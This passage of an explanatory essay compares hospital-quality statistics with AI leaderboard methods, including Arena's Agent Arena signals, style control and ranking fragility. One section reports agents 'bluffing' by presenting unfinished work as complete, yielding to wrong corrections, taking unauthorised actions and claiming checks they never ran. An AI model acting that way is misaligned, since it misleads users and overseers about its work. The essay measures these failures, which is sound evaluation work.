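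The table shows how patients' outcomes changed, in percentage points, when a hospital's rating was two standard deviations higher. The ratings came from earlier patients, so a patient's own death couldn't affect the hospital's rating.

| Published rating | Outcome | Ordinary regression | Ambulance method (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of recommended treatments | Death within a year | −0.4 | −3.8 (± 2.7) |
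| Patients' experience, from surveys | Death within a year | −0.6 | −2.8 (± 2.2) |
| Adjusted 30-day death rate | Death within 30 days | +1.1 | +2.1 (± 1.6) |
| Adjusted readmission rate | Readmission within 30 days | +1.4 | +2.7 (± 1.4) |
| Adjusted readmission rate | Death within a year | +0.6 | +0.5 (± 2.0) |

Each of the four ratings predicted at least one outcome that matters to patients. Hospitals two standard deviations apart on the adjusted death rate differ by 2.6 percentage points, and about four-fifths of that published difference also appeared among the ambulance patients. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and the published rates cover three conditions, while the ambulance patients had 29. The readmission rate, which Medicare uses to set penalties, predicted readmissions but not survival.

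Patients can't easily judge whether a doctor chose the right drug, yet those who arrived by ambulance were less likely to die at hospitals that earlier patients had rated highly. Opinions can therefore contain information about an objective outcome such as survival, although this doesn't show that votes on chatbots do.

The ambulance estimates are mostly larger than those from ordinary regression, as one would expect if better hospitals attract sicker patients and the records don't show how much sicker they are.

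The method fails if the ambulance companies themselves affect survival. Patients' ages and illnesses were similar whichever company came, but companies that favoured hospitals with high death rates drove about 0.7 miles further, on an average trip of 7 miles, and more often provided advanced life support. Doyle and colleagues adjusted for both differences, so the method still needs some statistical adjustment. It also provides little evidence about planned operations or chronic illness.

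### How far risk adjustment can be trusted

A rating can predict survival and still exaggerate the differences between hospitals. Chandra, Dalton and Staiger (2023), in *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?*, tested for this using hospital closures, which send many patients to other hospitals at once. They used the ratings to predict how outcomes in each postcode would change after a closure, then compared the predictions with the actual changes among Medicare patients with any of five common conditions.

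Adjusted ratings overstated the differences in deaths and readmissions by about 7% or less. If the ratings predicted that a closure would prevent 2 deaths per 100 patients, it prevented about 1.9. Unadjusted ratings overstated differences in deaths by 40% and in readmissions by 30%. This is strong evidence that Medicare-style risk adjustment removes most of this distortion on average. But adjusted ratings for cost and length of stay overstated differences by around 40%.

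*Evaluating hospital performance* (Pruckner and Schober, 2026), a study of four hospitals in Linz, Austria, is less reassuring about risk adjustment. The hospitals take turns admitting urgent cases on a three-week schedule, so the day a patient falls ill affects which hospital admits them. The study used this schedule as an instrument. Risk adjustment showed large differences in readmissions between the hospitals, but the differences estimated from the schedule were much smaller and not statistically significant. Adding patients' wages and education to the risk adjustment didn't always bring the two methods' results closer. For deaths, the two methods often agreed.

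The two studies can both be right. Chandra and colleagues tested whether ratings are correct on average over many closures, and ratings that are too high for some hospitals and too low for others can pass that test. But a patient in Linz has only four hospitals to compare, so an error in one hospital's rating matters.

Ambulance data alone can't give every hospital a reliable rating, because the choice of ambulance determines the hospital for too few patients. *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data* (Hull, 2018) therefore combines the noisy ambulance estimates with risk-adjusted predictions, which are more precise but possibly biased. In a simplified example, the ambulance data might put a hospital's death rate 4 points above average with a typical error of 4 points, while risk adjustment puts it 1 point above with a typical error of 1. Averaging the two figures, each weighted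 by one over its squared error, gives about 1.2 points above average, close to the more precise figure.

Hull also found that patients tend to reach hospitals that suit them. This makes any single ranking less useful for guiding patients, because the best hospital for the average patient may not be the best for someone whose doctor has already chosen well. When Hull simulated Medicare payments using the combined ratings, mostly the same types of hospital gained, but the amounts were larger.

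### One random model per session

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out whole jobs, such as building a website. The models work in many steps and use tools such as web search and bash, a program that runs typed commands. Arena recorded 128,244 sessions in one week, with an average of about 16 tool calls each.

Users don't compare two answers here. Arena draws one model at random for each session, doesn't tell the user which it is, and measures how the work goes. Each measurement is called a signal, and the score is the average effect of using a particular model:

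effect of model t = average over sessions of [Y(t) − Y]

As in Frauen and colleagues' scheme, Y(t) is the result a session would have had with model t, which statisticians call a potential outcome. Y is the result with a model drawn from a baseline mix, in which every model is usually equally likely. Nobody can observe the same session under two models. But because the draw doesn't depend on the user or the task, the sessions that got model t are a fair sample of all sessions, and their average result estimates the average of Y(t).

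Arena may draw some models more often than others, and the probabilities can change over time. It corrects for this with weights, much as it does for uneven pairings in its other rankings. Arena gives the formula, which for a single choice of model is:

estimated effect of t = (ΣwY / Σw, over sessions with t) − (ΣwY / Σw, over all sessions)

The weight w is q/p, where q is the model's probability in the baseline mix and p is its actual probability of being drawn for that session. The following example has two models and two weeks of 1,000 sessions each, with harder tasks in the second week.

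| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: sessions | 100 | 900 |
| Week 1: success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Week 2: sessions | 500 | 500 |
| Week 2: success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Success rate, unweighted | 55% | 59% |
| Success rate, weighted | 65% | 55% |
| Estimated effect | +5 points | −5 points |

X did better in both weeks but looks worse without weights, because most of its sessions came in the hard week. In week 1, X had a 10% chance of being drawn, so each of its sessions gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. In week 2, the weight is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. With these weights, both weeks count equally for both models.

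As in Arena's other rankings, weights can't help if X wasn't on the site at all in week 1. Arena reduces this problem by counting recent sessions more heavily.

The first leaderboard ranged from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. These scores are relative to the average model, so each depends on which other models are included. If three models succeed 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, their scores are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth joins with 80%, the first three drop to +5, −5 and −15, even though their success rates haven't changed.

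A single average also has the limitation that Hull found for hospitals. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because users can't pick the model that suits their task, but outside Arena they can. In August 2026 Arena added rankings for different kinds of task.

### The signals and their new definitions

Arena calculates an effect for each signal and averages these effects with equal weight. The table lists the signals at launch and in the version Arena described on 18 November 2026, when it introduced the Agent Arena Index.

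| Signal in June | What Arena measured | In November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval | Renamed task completion |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Kept |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the model | Redefined on 30 September |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the model needed to recover from its own error | Redefined on 12 October and renamed bash reliability |
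| Tool hallucination | Whether the model called a tool that doesn't exist | No longer among the signals |

Steerability and bash recovery both counted only sessions in which something had already gone wrong, so a model got no credit for avoiding mistakes. Suppose models V and W each get 800 simple tasks and 200 hard ones, and users correct every mistake once.

| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
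| Mistakes on simple tasks | 0 | 300 |
| Fixed after correction | – | 270 |
| Mistakes on hard tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed after correction | 50 | 50 |
| Share of mistakes fixed | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks right first time | 90% | 60% |
| Tasks right in the end | 95% | 92% |

V is as good as W on hard tasks and better on simple ones, yet W's share of mistakes fixed is 30 points higher. W's score benefits from 300 easy mistakes that V never made.

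Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It makes the two sets of 1,000 tasks comparable, but the signal uses only 100 of V's tasks and 400 of W's, and the models' behaviour determined which ones. The potential outcome is also undefined for some sessions, because whether V would have fixed a mistake has no answer if V wouldn't have made that mistake.

Hospital readmission rates have a similar problem, because only patients who leave hospital alive can return. A hospital that saves more of its sickest patients sends home more people who are likely to come back. Pruckner and Schober warn about this even though the Linz schedule makes assignment nearly random. In the ambulance study, patients who went to hospitals with higher death rates were 1.2 points less likely to be readmitted, which fits the warning. But the estimate was marginally significant and didn't hold up well in other checks.

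Arena gave this selection as a reason for both changes. It also said that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, an advantage the old steerability score had missed. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge and counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single one that the model resolves at once.

Bash reliability now measures failures per command, so a session with no failures counts in the model's favour. Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its old rules sometimes treated a search with no results as an error and missed errors inside longer commands, so an AI judge now examines what each command was for and what went wrong. Arena reported that many models' scores shifted. Because it made both changes at once, the shifts don't show how much the old selection had distorted the ranking.

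The new bash score still depends on how many commands the model chooses to run. If two models do the same job with one error each, the one that runs 20 commands has a failure rate of 5%, and the one that runs 5 has a rate of 20%. In the week Arena described, only 41% of sessions used bash, and whether a session uses it also depends partly on the model. Counting failures per assigned task would avoid both problems, but a model could then lower its rate by skipping commands that the job required.

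Arena may also switch models in the middle of a session if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user but complicates the comparison. Attributing the whole session to the first model gives it credit for the second model's work, while dropping the session leaves out the first model's failure. Attributing the session to the first model at least preserves the random assignment, and counting each switch as a failure would keep that model from benefiting from the switch.

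### Praise for work that looks finished

Three of the four signals in the November index depend on how users react. Random assignment ensures that one model doesn't get more generous users than another, but users may still praise a model for its cheerful tone or neat formatting. The estimated effect therefore covers the whole model, including its style. Separating out the effect of style would require randomising style as well, as in the trials LMSYS had said it looked forward to running.

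Users can also wrongly approve an agent's work. When the opening request had several parts, Arena found that agents completed every part 58% of the time, left a part incomplete 34% of the time and dropped one without saying so 8% of the time. Arena uses the term "bluffing" for presenting unfinished work as complete. A user who doesn't notice may click "approve", and the model then gets the same credit as one that did the whole job.

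Steerability can likewise reward a model for giving in. After a correction, agents sounded firm 26% of the time but declined to make the change only 2.7% of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault, since users are often right. But if a user wrongly "corrects" a working formula and is happy with the result, the model's steerability score improves even though it broke the formula.

In October 2026 Arena began to measure some of this separately with an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false claims about what the user said or wanted, and claims that unfinished work is complete. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they never performed. These failures don't count directly towards a model's score in the Agent Arena Index.

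## Standards for hospital outcome models, applied to leaderboards

Patients or their doctors usually choose the hospital, so most hospital comparisons still depend on adjustment, and statisticians have written standards for it. Krumholz, Brindis, Brush and co-authors (2006) set out seven requirements in a statement for the American Heart Association. Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2011) reviewed Medicare's models for a committee of statistical societies in the white paper *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, revised in January 2012.

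The National Quality Forum, a non-profit organisation that reviewed quality measures for Medicare, also required that risk factors be present at the start of care. Until 2014, it told developers to leave out patients' social circumstances. That year, an expert panel recommended including them if there was both a plausible reason to expect an effect and evidence of one. A trial of the new policy began in 2015. Under guidance from 2021, developers first explain how a factor could affect the outcome and then test whether it does.

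The table lists the Heart Association's requirements and what each would mean on a leaderboard.

| Hospital model | Leaderboard |
|---|---|
| A clear definition of the patients | A rule for which prompts, voters and votes count |
| Variables that make clinical sense | A reason for each variable beyond its power to predict votes |
| Good and timely data | Genuine votes, accurate labels and current models |
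| A reference time, with risk factors before it and outcomes after it | The moment the model begins its answer |
| An appropriate outcome over a standard period | A vote after a standard amount of use |
| A method that allows for grouped patients | Allowance for several votes by one person or on one prompt |
| Disclosure of the method and of its accuracy on original and separate data | Public code and a test on fresh votes |

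### Risk factors must come before care

The reference time is usually the patient's admission to hospital. Ash and colleagues show why it matters using cardiogenic shock, which New York leaves out of its surgeons' ratings. Shock strongly predicts death, but a patient may go into shock after admission because the hospital coordinated care badly. Adjusting for shock would then give the hospital a "pass".

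According to Ash and colleagues, everyone in the debate over Medicare's models agrees that the models should adjust for patients' health before admission but not for later events, such as infections or a long stay. The debate is about whether to adjust for attributes of the hospital, such as its location or number of beds.

On a leaderboard, the equivalent of hospital care begins when the model starts to answer. The answer's length, headings, bold type and tone all come after that, so adjusting for them breaks the rule against adjusting for what happens once care has begun. Ash and colleagues would leave out events after admission even if including them made predictions of death more accurate.

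Similarly, expert witnesses in American discrimination cases usually have to leave variables that the employer controls, such as job title, out of their adjustments. Suppose a company pays managers $80,000 and clerks $40,000. Half of the men but only a fifth of the women are managers, so men earn $60,000 on average and women $48,000. Adjusting for job title removes the whole $12,000 gap, even if the company caused it by refusing to promote women.

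The company might still defend the adjustment by proving that its promotions were fair. A leaderboard's operators would similarly have to show that extra length wins votes without helping voters. They would need randomised trials like those LMSYS had promised, and a check on whether readers of the longer answer understood more or made fewer mistakes. The size of the correction should also come from those trials, not from a regression on ordinary votes.

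Another defence is to narrow the question. Ash and colleagues note that Medicare could compare teaching hospitals only with each other, but a ratio of 1 would then mean that a hospital is typical of teaching hospitals. A style-controlled score is also a narrower measure, and a site misleads readers when it presents the score as the models' quality with a bias removed.

### Voters, data and the time of the vote

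AlpacaEval's 805 fixed instructions are a clearly defined set of prompts. Arena can state which votes it counts, but its visitors decide what to ask, and the mix of questions changes over time. Ash and colleagues suggest charting how ill each hospital's patients are beside the same chart for the whole country. Arena could publish the languages, tasks and dates of each model's battles beside those of the whole site, so readers could see which models had an unusual mix.

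Medicare's developers used medical records to check the models based on billing data, and New York audits its surgical data. Leaderboard votes are harder to check. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. In another study it cites, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Arena could look for careless voting by having experts judge a random sample of battles again, although experts may also disagree with voters because their tastes differ.

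Hospital measures often count deaths within a fixed period of 30 days, because a hospital can influence how long its patients stay. Voters on an arena decide when to vote. In the French audit, the link between bold text and winning was much weaker after several messages than after one. Adjusting afterwards for the number of messages would break the rule about the reference time, since the answers affect whether someone continues. It is better to set a minimum number of messages in advance, as Prolific did when it required three.

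### Several votes from one person

Patients of the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, and a statistical model has to allow for this. On a leaderboard, votes by the same person may resemble one another, as may votes on the same prompt. If each person casts m votes and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average vote is larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor of:

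1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person casts 30 votes and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.05, the variance is 2.45 times what it would be with independent votes. Ten thousand votes then contain as much information as about 4,100 independent ones, and the margin of error should be 57% wider. Making this correction requires knowing which votes came from the same person, and Compar:IA's data don't include that.

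### The dispute over hospital volume

Many hospitals treat too few patients to have a reliable death rate. In 2006 half of American hospitals had 15 or fewer Medicare patients with heart attacks, and a hospital with two such patients can only have a death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Medicare therefore moves the death and readmission rates of small hospitals most of the way towards the national average, although small hospitals may not be average.

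Jeffrey Silber and colleagues showed in 2010 that Medicare's model greatly underestimated heart attack deaths at hospitals with few cases. Adding each hospital's number of cases to the model made the estimates much more accurate. Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, tested the idea on 115,084 heart valve replacements at 1,166 hospitals. They moved each hospital's result towards those of hospitals with similar numbers of cases instead of towards the national average.

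| Operations at the hospital | Observed-to-expected ratio, whole group | Median ratio, Medicare's method | Star ratings that changed with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29.1% |
| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10.4% |

As a group, the smallest hospitals had 90% more deaths than expected, but Medicare's method made the typical one look average. With the new method, the groups' median ratios no longer differed significantly from their actual results.

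Glance and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Medicare's method doesn't distort the star ratings of hospitals with at least 25 cases, the minimum for publication, because most of those ratings stayed the same. This test is lenient because star ratings sort hospitals into five clusters, and two methods can sort them alike even if one gets the death rates wrong. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37% more deaths than expected, but under Medicare's method the typical one looked slightly better than average.

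Using volume can also be unfair to a good small hospital. Suppose a hospital has a ratio of 0.9, but so few cases that its own record gets a weight of 10%. Medicare's method would give it 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.99. Replacing the 1.0 with 1.9, the figure for the smallest hospitals, would give it 1.80, almost entirely because of deaths at other hospitals.

Ash and colleagues raise this objection and two more. A hospital's volume may be low because patients have learned to avoid its bad care, and low volume may also mean that the model underestimates how ill the hospital's patients are. They would rather explore other attributes first, such as the number of beds, and consider volume from earlier years less of a problem. But they insist that volume must not affect the expected deaths. If it did, small hospitals would face a lower standard, and a ratio of 1 would mean only that a hospital was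 typical for its size.

A model can use hospital attributes and still keep one national standard. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) calculates a hospital's expected deaths as the average number its patients would have had if each hospital in the country had treated them. The estimate of the hospital's own death rate can then account for its volume without lowering the standard. DOTmed's *New analysis finds Medicare program underestimates heart attack mortality rates* quotes researchers who argue that including more hospital attributes could improve the rankings.

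Answer length resembles hospital volume because it predicts votes and depends partly on the model. A new model with 50 votes has a very uncertain score, and Arena could improve the estimate by moving it towards the scores of models that write answers of similar length. If voters favour long answers, this would raise the early score of a long-winded model. Style control would lower that score, because it includes length in the standard that models are compared against. Ash and colleagues would not include volume in the standard for hospitals, so their case for using volume in hospital ratings doesn't support style control.

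### Confounders that nobody recorded

A model can meet all these requirements and still omit a confounder. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong the omitted confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value, a simple measure of that strength, in 2017.

Suppose that after adjustment, patients at hospital K die 1.5 times as often as patients at hospital L. Some of K's patients may be frail in ways that the records don't show. If frailty is x times as common at K and makes death y times as likely, the largest ratio of death rates it can produce on its own is:

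largest ratio = xy / (x + y − 1)

The E-value is the answer when x and y are equal. For an observed ratio R, it is:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a ratio of 1.5, this gives 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.37. To explain the whole difference, frailty would have to be at least 2.37 times as common at K and make death at least 2.37 times as likely. If the lower end of the confidence interval is 1.1, a confounder with a strength of 1.43 could make the difference statistically insignificant.

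The same calculation can test the claim that length itself wins votes. In LMSYS's regression, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time, so the ratio is 56/44, or 1.27, and the E-value is 1.86. The most obvious confounder is correctness. If a correct answer is three times as likely to win as a wrong one, correctness needs to be only about 1.5 times as common among the longer answers to explain the whole effect. That difference is plausible for the reasoning problems LMSYS had warned about, but much less so for greetings. A fairly ordinary confounder would therefore be enough, though the E-value can't show whether one exists.

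### How firm the ranks are

Chance can decide the order of closely matched models. Huang and colleagues used 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena to measure how few votes can determine the winner. Checking every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They then remove the most influential votes and recalculate the ranking.

Surprising results have the most influence. If the Bradley-Terry model gives a competitor a 95% chance of winning and the competitor loses, the difference between prediction and result is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. Removing two votes put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

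| Ranking | Removals that changed the leader | Total votes or games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human voters | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

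The result mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. It doesn't mean that the votes were bad, because the method looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. The basketball ranking is also fragile, even though nobody disputes who won those games. Huang and colleagues think MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, is sturdier because it has expert judges and carefully written questions. But it compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider. The treatment of ties also matters. In the first version of the paper, which left ties out, changing Chatbot Arena's leader required removing nine votes.

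*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a similar method on the same Chatbot Arena votes. Removing five votes or reversing three changed the leader. For an arena that compares web designs, the method needed 179 removals, while Huang and colleagues needed 18. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible set, so the true minimum may be lower.

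Rankings are more robust when they account for margins of error. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a test that counted a change in rank only if the new model's whole confidence interval lay above the old one's. Changing a rank then required altering about 13 times as many votes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, it took the removal of 19 votes instead of two. Random changes to the votes hardly affected the overall order. But deleting the most influential model, which had taken part in 6.2% of the votes, moved 28 others by up to ten places, so retiring one popular model can affect a ranking more than a few odd votes can.

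The leader's score is also likely to be too high, because the model that comes first in a close field has usually been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this excess, the winner's curse. They draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, such as 268 draws from 500 tasks, and rank the models again. They then measure how far the sample's winner scores above its own result on the full benchmark, and repeat this thousands of times:

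correction = √(m / N) × average excess

Here m is the number of tasks in each sample and N is the number in the benchmark. The square root scales the excess down because luck matters less with more tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on separate data, as the Heart Association's standard requires. They ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73.

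| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | After correction | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 of 208 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

The top tier contains models whose plausible ranks overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, 7 of the 13 new records set in 2025 were improvements smaller than the 0.9-point correction for luck in the choice of tasks. Halving the excess due to this luck takes about four times as many tasks. The correction covers only this luck, so any bias of the judge and the advantage of a developer who tested many variants in private both remain.

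Ash and colleagues suggest publishing probabilities, such as the chance that a hospital's true ratio is above 1.5, because readers tend to remember a single estimate and forget its margin of error. Arena instead publishes a rank spread for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole intervals lie above its own. Arena could add the probability that each model is really ahead of the next. If two models are 7 points apart, each with a margin of error of 10 points, that probability is about 83%, assuming their errors are independent.

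### Whether preferences need adjustment

Someone who trusts unadjusted votes can object that a preference leaderboard needs no correction. On this view, the length and headings of a chatbot's answers are part of what users get, so a model deserves its rank if people prefer its answers with them included.

Ash and colleagues give this view some support by distinguishing between judging hospitals and choosing one as a patient. In their example, one hospital treats mostly low-risk patients, 6% of whom die, and another treats very sick patients, 16% of whom die. Both did exactly as well as expected, so both have a ratio of 1, which doesn't help a particular patient choose between them. The patient should consider everything that affects survival, including hospital features such as a special cardiac unit. Someone choosing a chatbot can likewise treat its style as part of what they are choosing.

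This is a good argument against adjusting for response length on a leaderboard that claims only to measure what people prefer. But such a leaderboard still needs to correct for case mix and report how much of the ranking could be due to chance.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that voters would stand by their votes. Someone who prefers a confident answer about a lease and then loses their deposit because of it would probably want to change their vote. Hospitals can wait 30 days to see whether a patient survives, but people usually vote on a chatbot's answer before they have used it. An arena could show a sample of voters both answers again a week later and ask which had served them better. If they still favoured long, formatted answers as strongly as before, there would be little reason to adjust for style. If the preference had shrunk, the difference would give a first estimate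 of how much to adjust.
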